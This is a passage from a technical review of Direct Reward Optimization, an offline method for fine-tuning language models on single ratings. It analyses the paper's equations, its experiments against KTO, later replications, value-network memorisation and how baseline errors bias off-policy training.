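The first is to multiply the policy gradient by 1/τ, which removes the imbalance that Schulman and colleagues had to correct in their joint loss. Without this factor, at τ = 0.1, the first thumbs-up on the hard prompt would still give C = 0.9, but the policy step would be a tenth as large and the optimal log-ratio would be further away, at 2.30 instead of 0.841. Richemond and colleagues found that rescaling worked better and suspect that the original loss is ill-conditioned, meaning far more sensitive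 to one set of parameters than to the other. The rescaled updates are no longer the gradient of a single loss, but they are zero at the same points as the original gradient.

It is unclear how much rescaling contributed to the reported results. At the default τ = 1, the factor has no effect. At other values it should largely cancel, because the printed algorithm applies it before the optimiser, AdaFactor, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size. The factor would matter if the code applied it to the learning rate instead.

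The second choice is to use separate networks for the policy and the value function. Richemond and colleagues tried a shared version, in which the policy's logits also served as value outputs, and it performed much worse. Sharing a network would save memory, and the features that predict good text might also help predict ratings.

The paper also chooses several value outputs over one, but it is inconsistent about what that means. The main text contrasts a single value per batch with a value per token. An appendix describes the single-value version as "state-independent", which would make it one number for all prompts. The difference matters for implementation because if the value network received the response as well as the prompt, it could predict the rating. The loss would then be zero with the policy still at the reference, so the policy would learn nothing.

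### Three slips in the printed equations

The printed algorithm does not match the policy gradient. Dividing the correct gradient by τ gives the step direction (r − V_φ − τℓ) ∇_θ log π_θ. The algorithm includes the penalty's factor of τ in the value update but omits it from the policy update, which makes the direction (r − V_φ − ℓ) ∇_θ log π_θ.

At τ = 1 the two versions are identical, so the main results are unaffected. At other temperatures the printed updates conflict. For the hard prompt at τ = 5, the policy's errors are all zero only at the solution for τ = 1, where V = 0.159. But the value update there would move V towards 0.1 + 5 × 0.059 = 0.39, so the two networks cannot both converge. Anyone using the method at another temperature should derive the updates from the loss.

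The other two slips are less serious. The remark after the uniqueness theorem adds V* to log π* without first dividing V* by τ, which again makes no difference at τ = 1. The reversed sign of V in the appendix on cancellation is harmless if the network can learn any number, because it will learn −V* instead. It would cause an error only if someone computed V* separately and inserted it.

### The 2024 experiments

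Richemond and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 scored responses from several language models. They split it into records, each with one prompt, one response and one score, although the same prompt could appear in several records. They rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1. At a temperature of 1, a response that scores one standard deviation higher than another therefore has its relative probability multiplied by e.

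The models were T5-L, with 770 million parameters, and T5-XL, with 3 billion. T5 is an older family of Google models that use one network component to process the prompt and another to generate the response. Both models had already been tuned to follow instructions, and the tuned versions served as the reference policies. Training the larger model for 20,000 steps of 32 records each took about two days.

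Richemond and colleagues compared direct reward optimization with KTO, which uses a single reference point for all prompts. They had another language model, PaLM 2, choose the more helpful of two responses to the same prompt. The table gives the reported win rates.

| Comparison | T5-L | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% ± 0.3 | 81.5% ± 1.0 |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% ± 0.7 | 78.2% ± 0.7 |
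| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% ± 1.0 | 57.5% ± 0.8 |

The direct comparisons are roughly consistent with the rest of the table. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first two rows imply that DRO-V should beat KTO 64% of the time on the smaller model and 55% on the larger. DRO-V's lead is smaller on T5-XL, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

The margins are standard deviations over five sets of 1,000 test prompts. They measure how much the score depends on the choice of prompts, but not how much it would vary between training runs.

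### Ablations

All the ablations used T5-L. Temperature made a substantial difference to both methods, as the win rates against the starting model show.

| Method | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRO-V | 70.5% | 78.9% | 76.6% |
| KTO | 63.5% | 61.9% | 67.5% |

Richemond and colleagues tuned τ for KTO but used a default for their own method, DRO-V. They present this as a handicap for DRO-V, but the default was the best of the three values, so tuning would have led to the same value. KTO did best at the largest value tried and might have improved further at a higher one.

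The learning rate had less influence, except when the policy learned very slowly.

| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed for both networks | 73.7% | 78.7% | 78.9% | 78.4% |
| Changed for the value network only | 76.8% | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |

Making the value network learn 50 times faster raised the win rate by 2.3 points. The improvement is steady, which fits the earlier Trust-PCL finding that the value network should learn at least as fast as the policy. But it is small, and sampling error alone is about 1.3 points per win rate if each is based on 1,000 comparisons. Richemond and colleagues infer that the 1/τ factor must be all the more important, but these runs cannot show that because the factor was 1 in all of them.

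The architecture results give the most direct evidence on whether a learned normalizer is worth having. These models were trained for only 10,000 steps, so they score slightly lower than those in the main results.

| Win rate against the starting model | One value | Several values |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |
| One shared network | 57.6% | 55.5% |

Separating the policy and value networks had a far larger effect than using several values instead of one. When the two share a network, any correction to the value estimate also changes the token probabilities. With a shared network, using several values was slightly worse than using one.

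With separate networks, the version with several values had a win rate against the starting model 4.5 points higher than the version with one value, and it won 54.9% of direct comparisons between the two. If "one value" does mean a constant for all prompts, this is the paper's cleanest test of a prompt-dependent normalizer, and it modestly favours the learned network. In that case, the version with a constant already won 72.1% of comparisons with the starting model, so most of the improvement didn't require V to vary with the prompt.

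A variant, DRO-P, drops the value network. Richemond and colleagues say it beat the starting model but was less competitive than DRO-V, though they give no figures.

### Was KTO a fair comparison?

KTO needs a binary label, so Richemond and colleagues labeled a response desirable if its score was above the average of its training batch. With 32 records per batch and scores with a standard deviation of 1, that average typically varies by about 0.18 from batch to batch. A response with a near-average score could therefore count as desirable in one batch and undesirable in another.

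The conversion to binary labels also hides from KTO how far above average a response was, information that DRO-V still receives. Part of DRO-V's advantage may come from these finer ratings instead of from the value network. Training DRO-V on the same binary labels would have separated the two explanations, but the paper reports no such experiment, so it doesn't test the method's motivating case, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from a user. The scores came from GPT-4, and many prompts had more than one rated response, which makes V(x) easier to learn than it would be from ordinary user logs.

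Choosing the checkpoints introduces a smaller problem. The team saved the model every 2,000 steps, which gave up to 20 candidates for T5-L, and kept the version that PaLM 2 preferred most often over the starting model. Picking the highest of 20 noisy scores tends to overstate performance, perhaps by a point or two here, unless the final test uses separate prompts, and the paper doesn't mention any. Both methods went through the same selection, so it should distort the comparison between them less than the absolute win rates. It could still hide that a model peaked early and then got worse.

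Response length is a bigger worry. The paper prints eight pairs of responses from the T5-XL models, and DRO-V's is longer in all eight. One prompt asks whether a product review is a "Good Review" or a "Bad Review". KTO answers with the label, while DRO-V writes a long paragraph that calls the tone positive and the sentiment ambivalent but never gives the label. Richemond and colleagues attribute the judge's preferences to a combination of helpfulness and concision, which is hard to reconcile with these examples. Eight chosen examples don't establish that DRO-V generally writes more. But language-model judges often favour longer answers, and the paper reports no correction for length or for the order in which the judge saw the two responses.

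### Later tests

In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) trained their own version of DRO on UltraFeedback, again with instruction-tuned T5 models. The paper promotes a competing method, RPO, which replaces the value network with an estimate computed from the responses recorded for the same prompt. It compares DRO with KTO only on automatic text metrics. DRO scored higher than KTO on two measures of similarity to highly rated responses, BERTScore and ROUGE-L, at all three model sizes, but lower on BLEU at the two smaller sizes. These metrics measure resemblance to a particular answer, so they are weak evidence about helpfulness. Faye and colleagues also ran KTO at τ = 1, the worst of the three settings in the original study.

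The results from their language-model judges are more troubling for DRO. The table shows how often each judge preferred RPO to the starting model and to DRO.

| Judge and model size | RPO over the starting model | RPO over DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, small | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Mistral, large | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| Mistral, XL | 83.0% | 83.2% |
| LLaMA, small | 63.7% | 65.3% |
| LLaMA, large | 73.0% | 74.8% |
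| LLaMA, XL | 68.4% | 67.2% |

If DRO had improved the models as much as Richemond and colleagues found, RPO should have beaten DRO much less often than it beat the starting model, but it beat both almost equally often. This suggests that DRO gained little or nothing in the RPO experiments, although they included no reported direct comparison between DRO and the starting model. The result shows that the original gains aren't automatic, but a weak implementation could explain the discrepancy, as could differences in the judges, who were also allowed to answer "Neutral".

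Faye and colleagues argue that joint training is unstable because value estimates from logged data have high variance and the two networks depend on each other's errors. This is plausible, since the fitted value follows the policy, but their experiments compare outputs and training times and don't measure instability.

The closest thing to a test of DRO on a newer model is *ShiQ* (Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2025), from Cohere, which used DRO as a baseline on a model with 7 billion parameters. DRO reached a narrower range of rewards than ShiQ and another off-policy method, contrastive policy gradient. Two members of the original DRO team, Richemond and Tarassov, co-wrote *ShiQ*, so a careless implementation is less likely. ShiQ avoids a separate value network partly to save resources, since DRO-V has to train a second large model while also using the frozen reference.

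As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of DRO-V's advantage over KTO on a newer model. Matrenok and colleagues discuss DRO as an approximation to the loss they want to minimise, but their experiments on models of about 8 billion parameters compare against DPO and two other methods based on relative rewards. Higuchi and Suzuki, in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (2025), tested KTO and binary classifier optimization on unpaired UltraFeedback data, using Pythia and LLaMA models. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (2026) compares methods for single ratings on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3, using win rates corrected for response length. Its main comparisons are with KTO and Higuchi and Suzuki's method, not DRO-V.

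## What one response per prompt can identify

The uniqueness theorem for DRO assumes that the data policy μ can produce every response the reference policy can, and that the loss is averaged over all of them. Clavier and colleagues restate this as a condition on the dataset, which would have to contain every response the reference policy might write to each prompt. Real logs often contain only one response per prompt, in which case the training loss can reach zero without the policy learning anything from the ratings.

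### How the value network can absorb the ratings

Suppose that no prompt appears twice in the data and that the value network can output any number for each prompt. The training loss is

½ Σ_i (r_i − V(x_i) − τℓ_i)²,

where ℓ_i is the log-ratio of the logged response y_i. Leave the policy at the reference, so that every ℓ_i is zero, and set V(x_i) = r_i. Every term is now zero. No other solution has a lower loss, and the policy is exactly the one we started with.

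For any policy, not just the reference policy, setting V(x_i) = r_i − τℓ_i brings the loss to zero, so minimizing the loss does not favor one policy over another. A single record also barely constrains V. Because π(y|x) cannot exceed 1, a perfect fit requires only that V(x) be at least r + τ log π_ref(y|x). For a 300-token response with an average log-probability of −1 per token under π_ref, that lower bound is r − 300 at τ = 1.

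The solution gradient descent reaches depends on how fast each network learns. Both updates are proportional to the same error C, so each network removes part of it. Suppose the only record for the hard prompt from earlier is a thumbs-up, with ten equally likely responses, τ = 1 and V starting at 0.1. The table shows the result of repeating small updates on that record until the error vanishes.

| Quantity | True optimum | Equal learning rates | V learns ten times faster |
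|---|---|---|---|
| V | 0.159 | 0.586 | 0.926 |
| Log-ratio of the approved response | 0.841 | 0.414 | 0.074 |
| Probability of the approved response | 0.232 | 0.151 | 0.108 |

All three columns fit the record perfectly. In the last one, the value network's estimate accounts for nearly all of the thumbs-up, and the policy has barely moved from 0.1.

A literature search in October 2026 found no paper that makes this point about DRO. Richemond and colleagues come closest, noting in an appendix that one sample is not enough to estimate a variance. The derivation below shows that this is the same problem.

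### What keeps the policy learning

During the first pass through the data, V has not yet trained on the current record, so V(x_i) is a prediction from other prompts and r_i − V(x_i) still contains the rating. From the second pass on, V can return a rating memorised earlier, which is why stopping early protects the policy.

Limited capacity also helps, because it forces the value network to give similar prompts similar values. If a thousand users ask for a cover letter in slightly different words, a smooth V treats their ratings almost like a thousand ratings of one prompt. It can match only their average, and the policy has to fit the remaining variation. But some of that variation may come from real differences in V*. If one user's request was harder and the network is too inflexible to give it a lower value, the response will look worse than it was. A network with too much flexibility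 can fit every rating by itself, which leaves nothing for the policy to fit.

The third protection is a prompt that recurs. V gives one number per prompt, so it cannot match two different ratings at once.

### Two responses give a squared loss on pairs

To see what recurring prompts contribute, write u(x,y) = r(x,y) − τ log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The DRO loss is then ½E[(u − V(x))²], and for a fixed policy the best V is the fitted value, which is the mean of u under μ. Richemond and colleagues put that mean back into the loss, which leaves a function of the policy alone:

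L(π) = ½ E_x[Var_μ(u | x)].

This is half the variance of u among the responses to one prompt. It is zero when u is the same for every response, as the prompt-level equation requires. If each prompt has only one response, the variance in the data is zero for every policy, so removing the value network doesn't solve the problem.

With two independent responses to the same prompt, the variance of u equals half the expected squared difference between its two values. Hence

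L(π) = ¼ E[(r₁ − r₂ − τ(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂))²], with y₁ and y₂ drawn from μ.

The value cancels, just as it does in DPO. The DRO paper's version has ½ instead of ¼ and draws the responses from π. The correct factor is ¼. For example, if u is 0 or 1 with equal probability, half its variance is ⅛, which is ¼ of the average squared difference of ½. The wrong factor only rescales the loss. Sampling from π matters more, because it would require generating new responses and having someone rate them, which offline training rules out.

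Richemond and colleagues also point out the link to IPO, a method that learns from comparisons with a squared loss. Replacing r₁ − r₂ with 1 whenever a rater prefers y₁ gives the IPO loss. A thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on the same prompt differ by 1, so the two losses agree up to a constant factor for such a pair. The DRO version also uses pairs with equal ratings, pulling the log-ratios of the two responses together.

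If V fits each prompt exactly, a prompt with k responses leaves on average (k − 1)/k of the true loss for the policy. That is none of the loss for one response, half for two and three quarters for four. The remainder is a squared loss over all pairs of responses to that prompt. A value network that memorised every prompt would therefore turn DRO into a pairwise method, and prompts with a single response would contribute nothing to the policy's training.

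It is an open question whether that would be a loss. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares fitting reward values with fitting the differences between them, using data with several responses per prompt. Taking differences removes the bias caused by terms that depend only on the prompt, but fitting the values themselves can give less noisy estimates if the model has the right form. Neither approach was better in every experiment. For DRO, this suggests that a separate V is most useful when the network can represent V* well and many prompts have no second response to compare.

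### How many responses UltraFeedback holds

The DRO experiments used records with one response each, but the records came from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which has four responses to each instruction. The dataset contains 63,967 instructions and 255,864 responses, with four models chosen at random from a pool of 17 to respond to each instruction. For the detailed ratings, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses together to keep its standards consistent, an advantage that user ratings don't have.

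If Richemond and colleagues trained on the whole release, their default run on the smaller model made about five passes through the data (40,000 steps of 32 records, or 1.28 million). V would have been trained on each prompt about 20 times, with ample opportunity to memorise. But with four responses per prompt, even complete memorisation would have left three quarters of the loss. This may also explain why a faster value network slightly improved their results, when on isolated records it should have left the policy little to learn from. DRO-V's reported gains are consistent with a policy that learned mostly from differences between responses to the same prompt. Keeping one random response per prompt would have tested this, but they report no such run.

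Ethayarajh and colleagues ran that test for KTO. They kept one response from each UltraFeedback pair, which halved the data. KTO's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 50.0%, still well above the 40.0% that DPO reached with both responses. On another dataset, OpenAssistant, keeping one response per prompt removed 72% of the data, and KTO again beat DPO. These results show that a policy can be trained on isolated ratings, but not that DRO-V can do it, because DRO-V learns a separate number for each prompt that could fit the rating by itself, and KTO has no such number.

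Faye and colleagues assert that DRO, KTO and their own RPO all require several responses per prompt. The results above contradict this for KTO, but the claim is right for RPO. RPO replaces V(x) with τ log Σ_j π_ref(y_j|x) exp(r_j/τ), summed over the logged responses. With one response, this equals r + τ log π_ref(y|x). Substituting it into their loss cancels the rating and leaves ½(log π(y|x))², which trains the model to copy every logged response regardless of its rating.

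Faye and colleagues also trained RPO on 25% of the responses to each prompt, presumably one of four. GPT-4o, as judge, preferred the result to a supervised fine-tuning baseline, also trained on UltraFeedback, in 78% to 86% of comparisons. That is only 3 to 4 points lower than with the full data. If 25% means one response, the loss did not depend on the ratings, so most of RPO's advantage over that baseline must come from something other than the ratings.

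Even four responses per prompt determine only the differences between them, so probability can still drift to text outside the data, with V rising to compensate. In the version of the RPO study that includes models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the DRO policy's divergence from the reference keeps growing during training for LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, as it would if probability were drifting this way. But Faye and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for every method, 20 times what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for KTO on models of about that size, so the updates may have been too large.

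### Fitting the value on other records

Cross-fitting is a standard statistical remedy for a model that memorises the observations it is supposed to help analyse. *Optimal multi-action treatment allocation* (2023), a study of a field experiment on immigrant naturalization, describes it as a cure for "own-observation bias". The analyst splits the data into parts and predicts each observation with a model trained only on the other parts. For DRO, this would mean training one value network on each half of the records, then updating the policy on each record with the network that had not seen its rating.

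Cross-fitting can make a large difference. *Debiased Machine Learning without Sample-Splitting for Stable Estimators* (2022) reports simulations that estimate a treatment effect after subtracting predictions from a nearest-neighbour model, which can reproduce its own training data. With 50 observations and no cross-fitting, the estimate was off by 0.500 in every simulation, regardless of the data. With two-part cross-fitting, the average error fell to 0.010 and the spread across simulations rose from zero to 0.200. The paper is mainly about estimators stable enough to do without splitting, meaning that removing one observation hardly changes them. A value network may be stable enough if it generalises well, but not if it has memorised its ratings.

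The literature search found no test of cross-fitting with DRO. In related work, *Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026) cross-fits corrections while training a language model to imitate teacher models, and keeps all responses to a prompt in the same part of the data. With DRO, separating them might be better, because another response to the same prompt is the best available evidence about V(x). If the other half contained one such response and V had memorised it, the policy's error would be u₁ − u₂, the same difference as in the pairwise loss.

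Cross-fitting would add computation here because it needs an extra value network, and both networks have to follow the policy as it changes. It would also be inexact, because the policy trains on all the records and can pass some information about a rating to the value network that wasn't trained on it. If the prompts have little in common, each network can do no better than predict roughly the overall average. The policy would still learn something, but from a nearly constant baseline.

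### DRO-P and the variance across a batch

DRO-P, the variant without a value network, uses such a baseline. It replaces the variance within a prompt with the variance across a training batch, where each record generally has a different prompt. This is equivalent to setting V to the batch average of u. A single average cannot memorise individual ratings, so DRO-P works even when no prompt recurs.

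The price becomes clear when we split the total variance into its two parts. For a large batch,

½ Var(u) = ½ E_x[Var_μ(u | x)] + ½ Var_x(V^π(x)).

The first part is the loss we want. The second is the variation in fitted values between prompts, which the policy can lower by giving easy and hard prompts similar values. At π*, the first part is zero but the second is half the variance of V*. Training will therefore generally move the policy away from the optimum unless V* is the same for all prompts.

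Suppose the three prompts from the first table, with soft values of 0.159, 0.620 and 0.935, are equally common, so their average soft value is 0.571. At π*, every logged response to the easy prompt has an error of +0.364, so DRO-P makes even the rejected ones more likely. Every response to the hard prompt has an error of −0.412, so even the approved ones become less likely. These effects would cancel on average if the responses came from the current policy, but logged responses generally don't.

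The printed DRO-P algorithm also does not match its own loss. Differentiating the variance gives a policy update weighted by r minus the batch average, but the algorithm uses r alone. The mismatch made little difference on UltraFeedback, where the scores had been rescaled to average zero. With thumbs-up coded as 1 and thumbs-down as 0, the algorithm would push up the probability of every approved response without directly pushing down that of rejected ones. The printed penalty is also twice as large as it should be, which is equivalent to doubling τ.

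Because DRO-P did less well than DRO-V, Richemond and colleagues conclude that the best results need both a policy and a value function. Their comparison used data with up to four responses per prompt, where memorisation posed little risk to DRO-V. DRO-P's cruder baseline could work better on logs where prompts never recur, but the DRO paper doesn't test that case.

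## How an error in the value estimate biases the policy

A single baseline for every prompt is too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones. A value network makes similar errors when it does not distinguish between two prompts or when its estimates lag behind the policy. When training uses logged responses, a wrong baseline changes the policy that training converges to, whereas in most reinforcement learning it only makes the updates noisier.

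### Why a baseline is free on-policy and not off-policy

A policy-gradient method weights ∇log π(y|x) by r − V. If the responses come from the current policy, the average contribution of V is

V Σ_y π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) = V ∇ Σ_y π(y|x) = V ∇1 = 0.

*On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives this one-line proof for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action.

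When the responses are logged, the average is taken over the data distribution μ. If each response has its own logit, the average derivative of log π with respect to the logit of y is μ(y|x) − π(y|x), so subtracting V adds −V [μ(y|x) − π(y|x)] to that logit's update. A positive V therefore lowers the logits of responses that are more common in the data than in the policy's own output, and a negative V raises them. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting a baseline c adds −c KL(μ ‖ π) to the loss, so a positive baseline pushes the policy away from the data.

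The classical fix is importance weighting, which multiplies each record's update by π(y|x)/μ(y|x) to turn the average under μ back into an average under π. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, show that the choice of baseline then no longer affects the expected update. But the ratio for a response is the product of its token ratios. If each token of a 300-token response is 2% more likely under the policy than under μ, the ratio is about 380, and a few such responses can dominate a batch. Practitioners therefore usually truncate or clip the ratios, but Han and Hu point out that the baseline then affects the expected update again. With user logs, μ is often unknown, so it may be impossible to compute the ratios at all.

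The alternative is a KL penalty together with the right baseline. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, prove that a broad class of off-policy updates can leave π* in place only with full importance weights or with a baseline that equals the soft value at π*. The reason is easy to see for unweighted updates. At π*, the reward minus τ times the log-ratio equals V* for every response. With a baseline b, every record then has the same error, V* − b, and the average update to the logit of y is

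(V* − b) [μ(y|x) − π*(y|x)].

This is zero for all responses only if b = V* or the data comes from π*. DRO has no importance weights, so it needs an accurate V.

### The policy that a wrong value produces

Suppose V is wrong and stays fixed while the policy trains until it minimises the DRO loss. Richemond and colleagues find that policy with a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint that probabilities sum to one. Assume that μ gives every response positive probability, and write ℓ(y) for the log-ratio of response y. Dropping the prompt from the notation, setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

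−τ [μ(y)/π(y)] [r(y) − V − τℓ(y)] + λ = 0,

where λ is the multiplier. With k = λ/τ, this becomes

r(y) − V − τℓ(y) = k π(y)/μ(y).

Multiplying both sides by μ(y) and summing over the responses turns the right side into k and the left side into the average error on the logged data, so k = V^π − V, the fitted value minus the value used.

The sign of k shows whether V is too low or too high. If k is positive, the equation gives τℓ(y) < r(y) − V for every response, so π(y) < π_ref(y) exp([r(y) − V]/τ). Summing over responses gives 1 < exp([V* − V]/τ), which means V < V*. If k is negative, the inequalities reverse and V > V*.

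In this example, two responses have ratings 1 and 0. The reference policy and the data policy both give each response a probability of 0.5, and τ = 1, so V* = 0.620. Solving the equation numerically gives the following policies. The last column shows the temperature at which a correct V would have produced the same policy.

| Fixed V | k | Probability of the better response | Equivalent temperature |
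|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.657 | 1.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.101 | 0.714 | 1.09 |
| 0.620 (V*) | 0 | 0.731 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.291 | 0.792 | 0.75 |

A value estimate that is too low makes training more cautious than it should be for the chosen τ, and one that is too high makes it more aggressive. An overestimate of 0.38 moves the better response's probability by 0.061, nearly as much as an underestimate of 0.62, which moves it by 0.074.

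### How far the policy can move

Proposition 1 of the DRO paper limits the damage. If π_V is the policy trained against a fixed V, then for every response

|log [π_V(y)/π*(y)]| ≤ (2/τ) max_y |(V^{π_V} − V)(1 − π_V(y)/μ(y))|.

The proof is short. Let g(y) = log [π_V(y)/π*(y)]. Replacing r in the equation for k with V* + τ log(π*/π_ref) gives

τ g(y) = V* − V − k π_V(y)/μ(y).

Now subtract the average of this equation under μ. The constant V* − V disappears, which leaves

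τ [g(y) − ḡ] = k [1 − π_V(y)/μ(y)],

where ḡ is the average of g under μ. Let ε be the largest absolute value of the right side, divided by τ. Every g(y) then lies within ε of ḡ. But g can't be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because both policies sum to one. So ḡ is within ε of zero, and every g(y) is within 2ε of zero.

In the two-response example, the largest actual error is 0.24 at V = 0, where the bound is 0.35, and 0.26 at V = 1, where the bound is 0.34, so the bound is reasonably tight in this example. But π_V appears on both sides of the inequality, so the bound can't be calculated before training the policy whose error it limits.

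For small errors we can remove π_V. Let S = Σ_y π*(y)²/μ(y). Because the probabilities must still sum to one, k is approximately (V* − V)/S, and

log [π_V(y)/π*(y)] ≈ [(V* − V)/τ] [1 − (π*(y)/μ(y))/S].

At V = 0.5, this predicts a log-probability error of 0.067 for the worse response, while the exact value is 0.062. The effect of an error in V depends on its size relative to τ. For a response that is much more common in the data than under π*, the second bracket is close to 1. Underestimating V by 0.1 would then raise the response's probability by about 10% at τ = 1, but multiply it by roughly e at τ = 0.1. If the data comes from π* itself, the second bracket is zero for every response, so the baseline can take any value without biasing the policy, just as in on-policy training.

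### A hidden penalty on distance from the data

Richemond and colleagues stop at the bound, but their condition has another reading. Hold k fixed at its final value and consider the problem of maximising

J(π) − (k/2) Σ_y π(y)²/μ(y),

where J is the usual KL-regularised objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives r(y) − τℓ(y) − k π(y)/μ(y) = constant, which is the condition above with V as the constant. The added sum is one plus the chi-squared divergence of π from μ, a measure of distance that grows quickly when the policy favours responses that are rare in the data. An underestimated V therefore amounts to an extra penalty for leaving the data. An overestimated V does the opposite and pays the policy to leave.

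The effective rating of each response under the policy is r − kπ/μ. Suppose that a response makes up 0.1% of the data. If the policy raised its probability to 10%, π/μ would be 100, so with k = 0.1 the effective rating would be 10 points lower than r. A thumbs-up is worth only one point, so the policy won't raise the probability nearly that much. The ordinary KL penalty is much gentler because it grows with the logarithm of a ratio.

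As V becomes very low, the penalty dominates and the policy approaches a copy of the data. In the two-response example, V = −5 already lowers the probability of the better response to 0.538. An underestimate therefore at worst turns training into imitation of μ, while the harm from an overestimate has no such limit.

Setting V above V* can also give the loss a false minimum, whereas for any V below V* the loss has exactly one stationary point. In the same example with V = 3, a policy that starts with a probability below 0.32 on the better response converges to a second minimum near 0.10. Training from the reference policy, which gives that response a probability of 0.5, would avoid this minimum.

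The three prompts from earlier sections show how unequal the two kinds of error can be. Here V is fixed at 0.571, the average of the prompts' soft values, and the data again come from the reference policy with τ = 1.

| Approval rate under the reference | V − V* | Approval under π* | Approval with V = 0.571 | J under π* | J with V = 0.571 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.412 | 0.232 | 0.404 | 0.159 | 0.085 |
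| 0.5 | −0.049 | 0.731 | 0.724 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| 0.9 | −0.364 | 0.961 | 0.952 | 0.935 | 0.934 |

On the easy prompt, an error of 0.364 barely lowers the policy's score. On the hard prompt, a similar error in the other direction gives a policy that scores 0.085, below the untrained reference's 0.100. The approval rate rises, but the divergence penalty is larger than the gain in ratings, as if the temperature had been 0.55 instead of 1. As with DRO-P's batch average, every record for the hard prompt pushes down the probability of its own response at π*. Rejected responses make up nine tenths of the records, so they are pushed down the most, and the probability they lose goes to the approved response.

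This is a reason to prefer underestimates when V is uncertain. The mean reward of the reference policy, a common substitute for V*, is never above V*, so any error it introduces is an underestimate.

All these calculations assume that each response has its own parameter and that the average over μ is exact. A language model shares its parameters among all responses, so an error on one prompt also affects others, and the sizes of the effects will differ from those calculated here.

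### What happens without a KL penalty

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak et al., 2025) studies the same bias in a simpler algorithm, AsymRE. AsymRE follows the average of (r − V)∇log π over logged responses, with no KL penalty or importance weights. The experimenter chooses the number V. With 0/1 ratings, V = 0 trains only on approved responses and V = 1 trains only on rejected ones.

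They prove that everything depends on whether V is below the data policy's mean reward. If it is, the policy converges to

π(y) = max(μ(y)[r(y) − V] − t, 0) / (mean reward − V),

where t makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy is at least as good as the data policy. Once V reaches the mean reward, the policy generally collapses onto a single response, and it can be worse than the data. Above the mean, the response it collapses onto can depend on where training started.

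When V is below every reward, t is zero and the limiting policy is μ(r − V) divided by the difference between the mean reward and V. Our equation for k gives the same policy when τ is zero.

A baseline below the mean can still be too high to keep the best response. Suppose the data contains three responses, with ratings 1, 0.8 and 0 and frequencies 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The mean reward is 0.5. At V = 0, the policy gives probability 0.2 to the best response and 0.8 to the second best. At V = 0.4, it gives all the probability to the second best, because that response is so much more common in the data. The best response disappears once V reaches 1/3. Arnal and colleagues also consider repeated rounds in which each new policy generates the next dataset, and they prove that these reach the highest reward only if V is below such a cutoff. But a very low V makes progress slow.

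DRO is consistent with this theory even though its baseline, V*, is normally above the reference policy's mean reward. DRO also subtracts τ times the log-ratio, which stops it from pushing a rejected response down forever. With this term, the threshold between pulling towards the data and pushing away from it is V* rather than the mean reward.

Arnal and colleagues tested their account on artificial choice problems and by training Llama 8B and Qwen 3B on reasoning tasks. They conclude that a conservatively low baseline is the right choice off-policy. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) provides less decisive evidence from a separate test, which compared AsymRE with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that subtracts the mean reward of several responses to the same prompt. AsymRE averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks,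 and GRPO averaged 46.4%.

| Benchmark | GRPO | AsymRE |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 | 63.3 | 58.8 |
| AIME24 | 23.1 | 22.0 |
| AIME25 | 18.5 | 14.2 |
| MATH500 | 70.2 | 79.2 |
| Olympiad | 40.4 | 43.8 |
| Minerva | 29.0 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | 80.4 | 85.8 |

AsymRE did worse than the other method on all three sets of competition problems from the AMC and AIME and better on the other four benchmarks. The methods also differ in ways other than their baselines, so the test can't isolate the effect of lowering V.

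Le Roux and colleagues found the opposite of what AsymRE would predict. They trained Llama 3 8B on its own solutions to GSM8K problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. One dataset of 50,000 solutions contained 10% correct answers and another of the same size contained 50%. They then varied the baseline c, which changes the relative weight of correct and incorrect answers. If a share p of the solutions is correct, correct answers receive a share

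p(1 − c) / [1 + (1 − 2p)c]

of the total weight. Accuracy peaked when this share was about 10–20% in both datasets, and it fell markedly once the share exceeded 50%. Setting c to the mean reward, 2p − 1, always gives a share of exactly 50%. The best baselines were therefore well above the mean. For the balanced dataset, whose mean reward was 0, they were between 0.6 and 0.8.

The likely explanation is that their method, TOPR, also limits the updates for incorrect answers. It multiplies each of these updates by π/μ, capped at 1. As the policy becomes less likely to produce an incorrect answer, the update against that answer shrinks, so a high baseline doesn't drive the answer's probability towards zero without limit. AsymRE has no such mechanism. When Le Roux and colleagues ran plain off-policy REINFORCE, which also lacks it, most of the model's answers were degenerate by the end of training.

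The best baseline therefore depends on what stops the policy from lowering the probability of bad responses indefinitely. In DRO, the log-ratio term does this, but it works as intended only when V equals V*. Neither set of experiments deliberately added an error to V in a KL-regularised method, so the bias derived here has not been tested directly on a language model.

### Lowering the baseline on purpose

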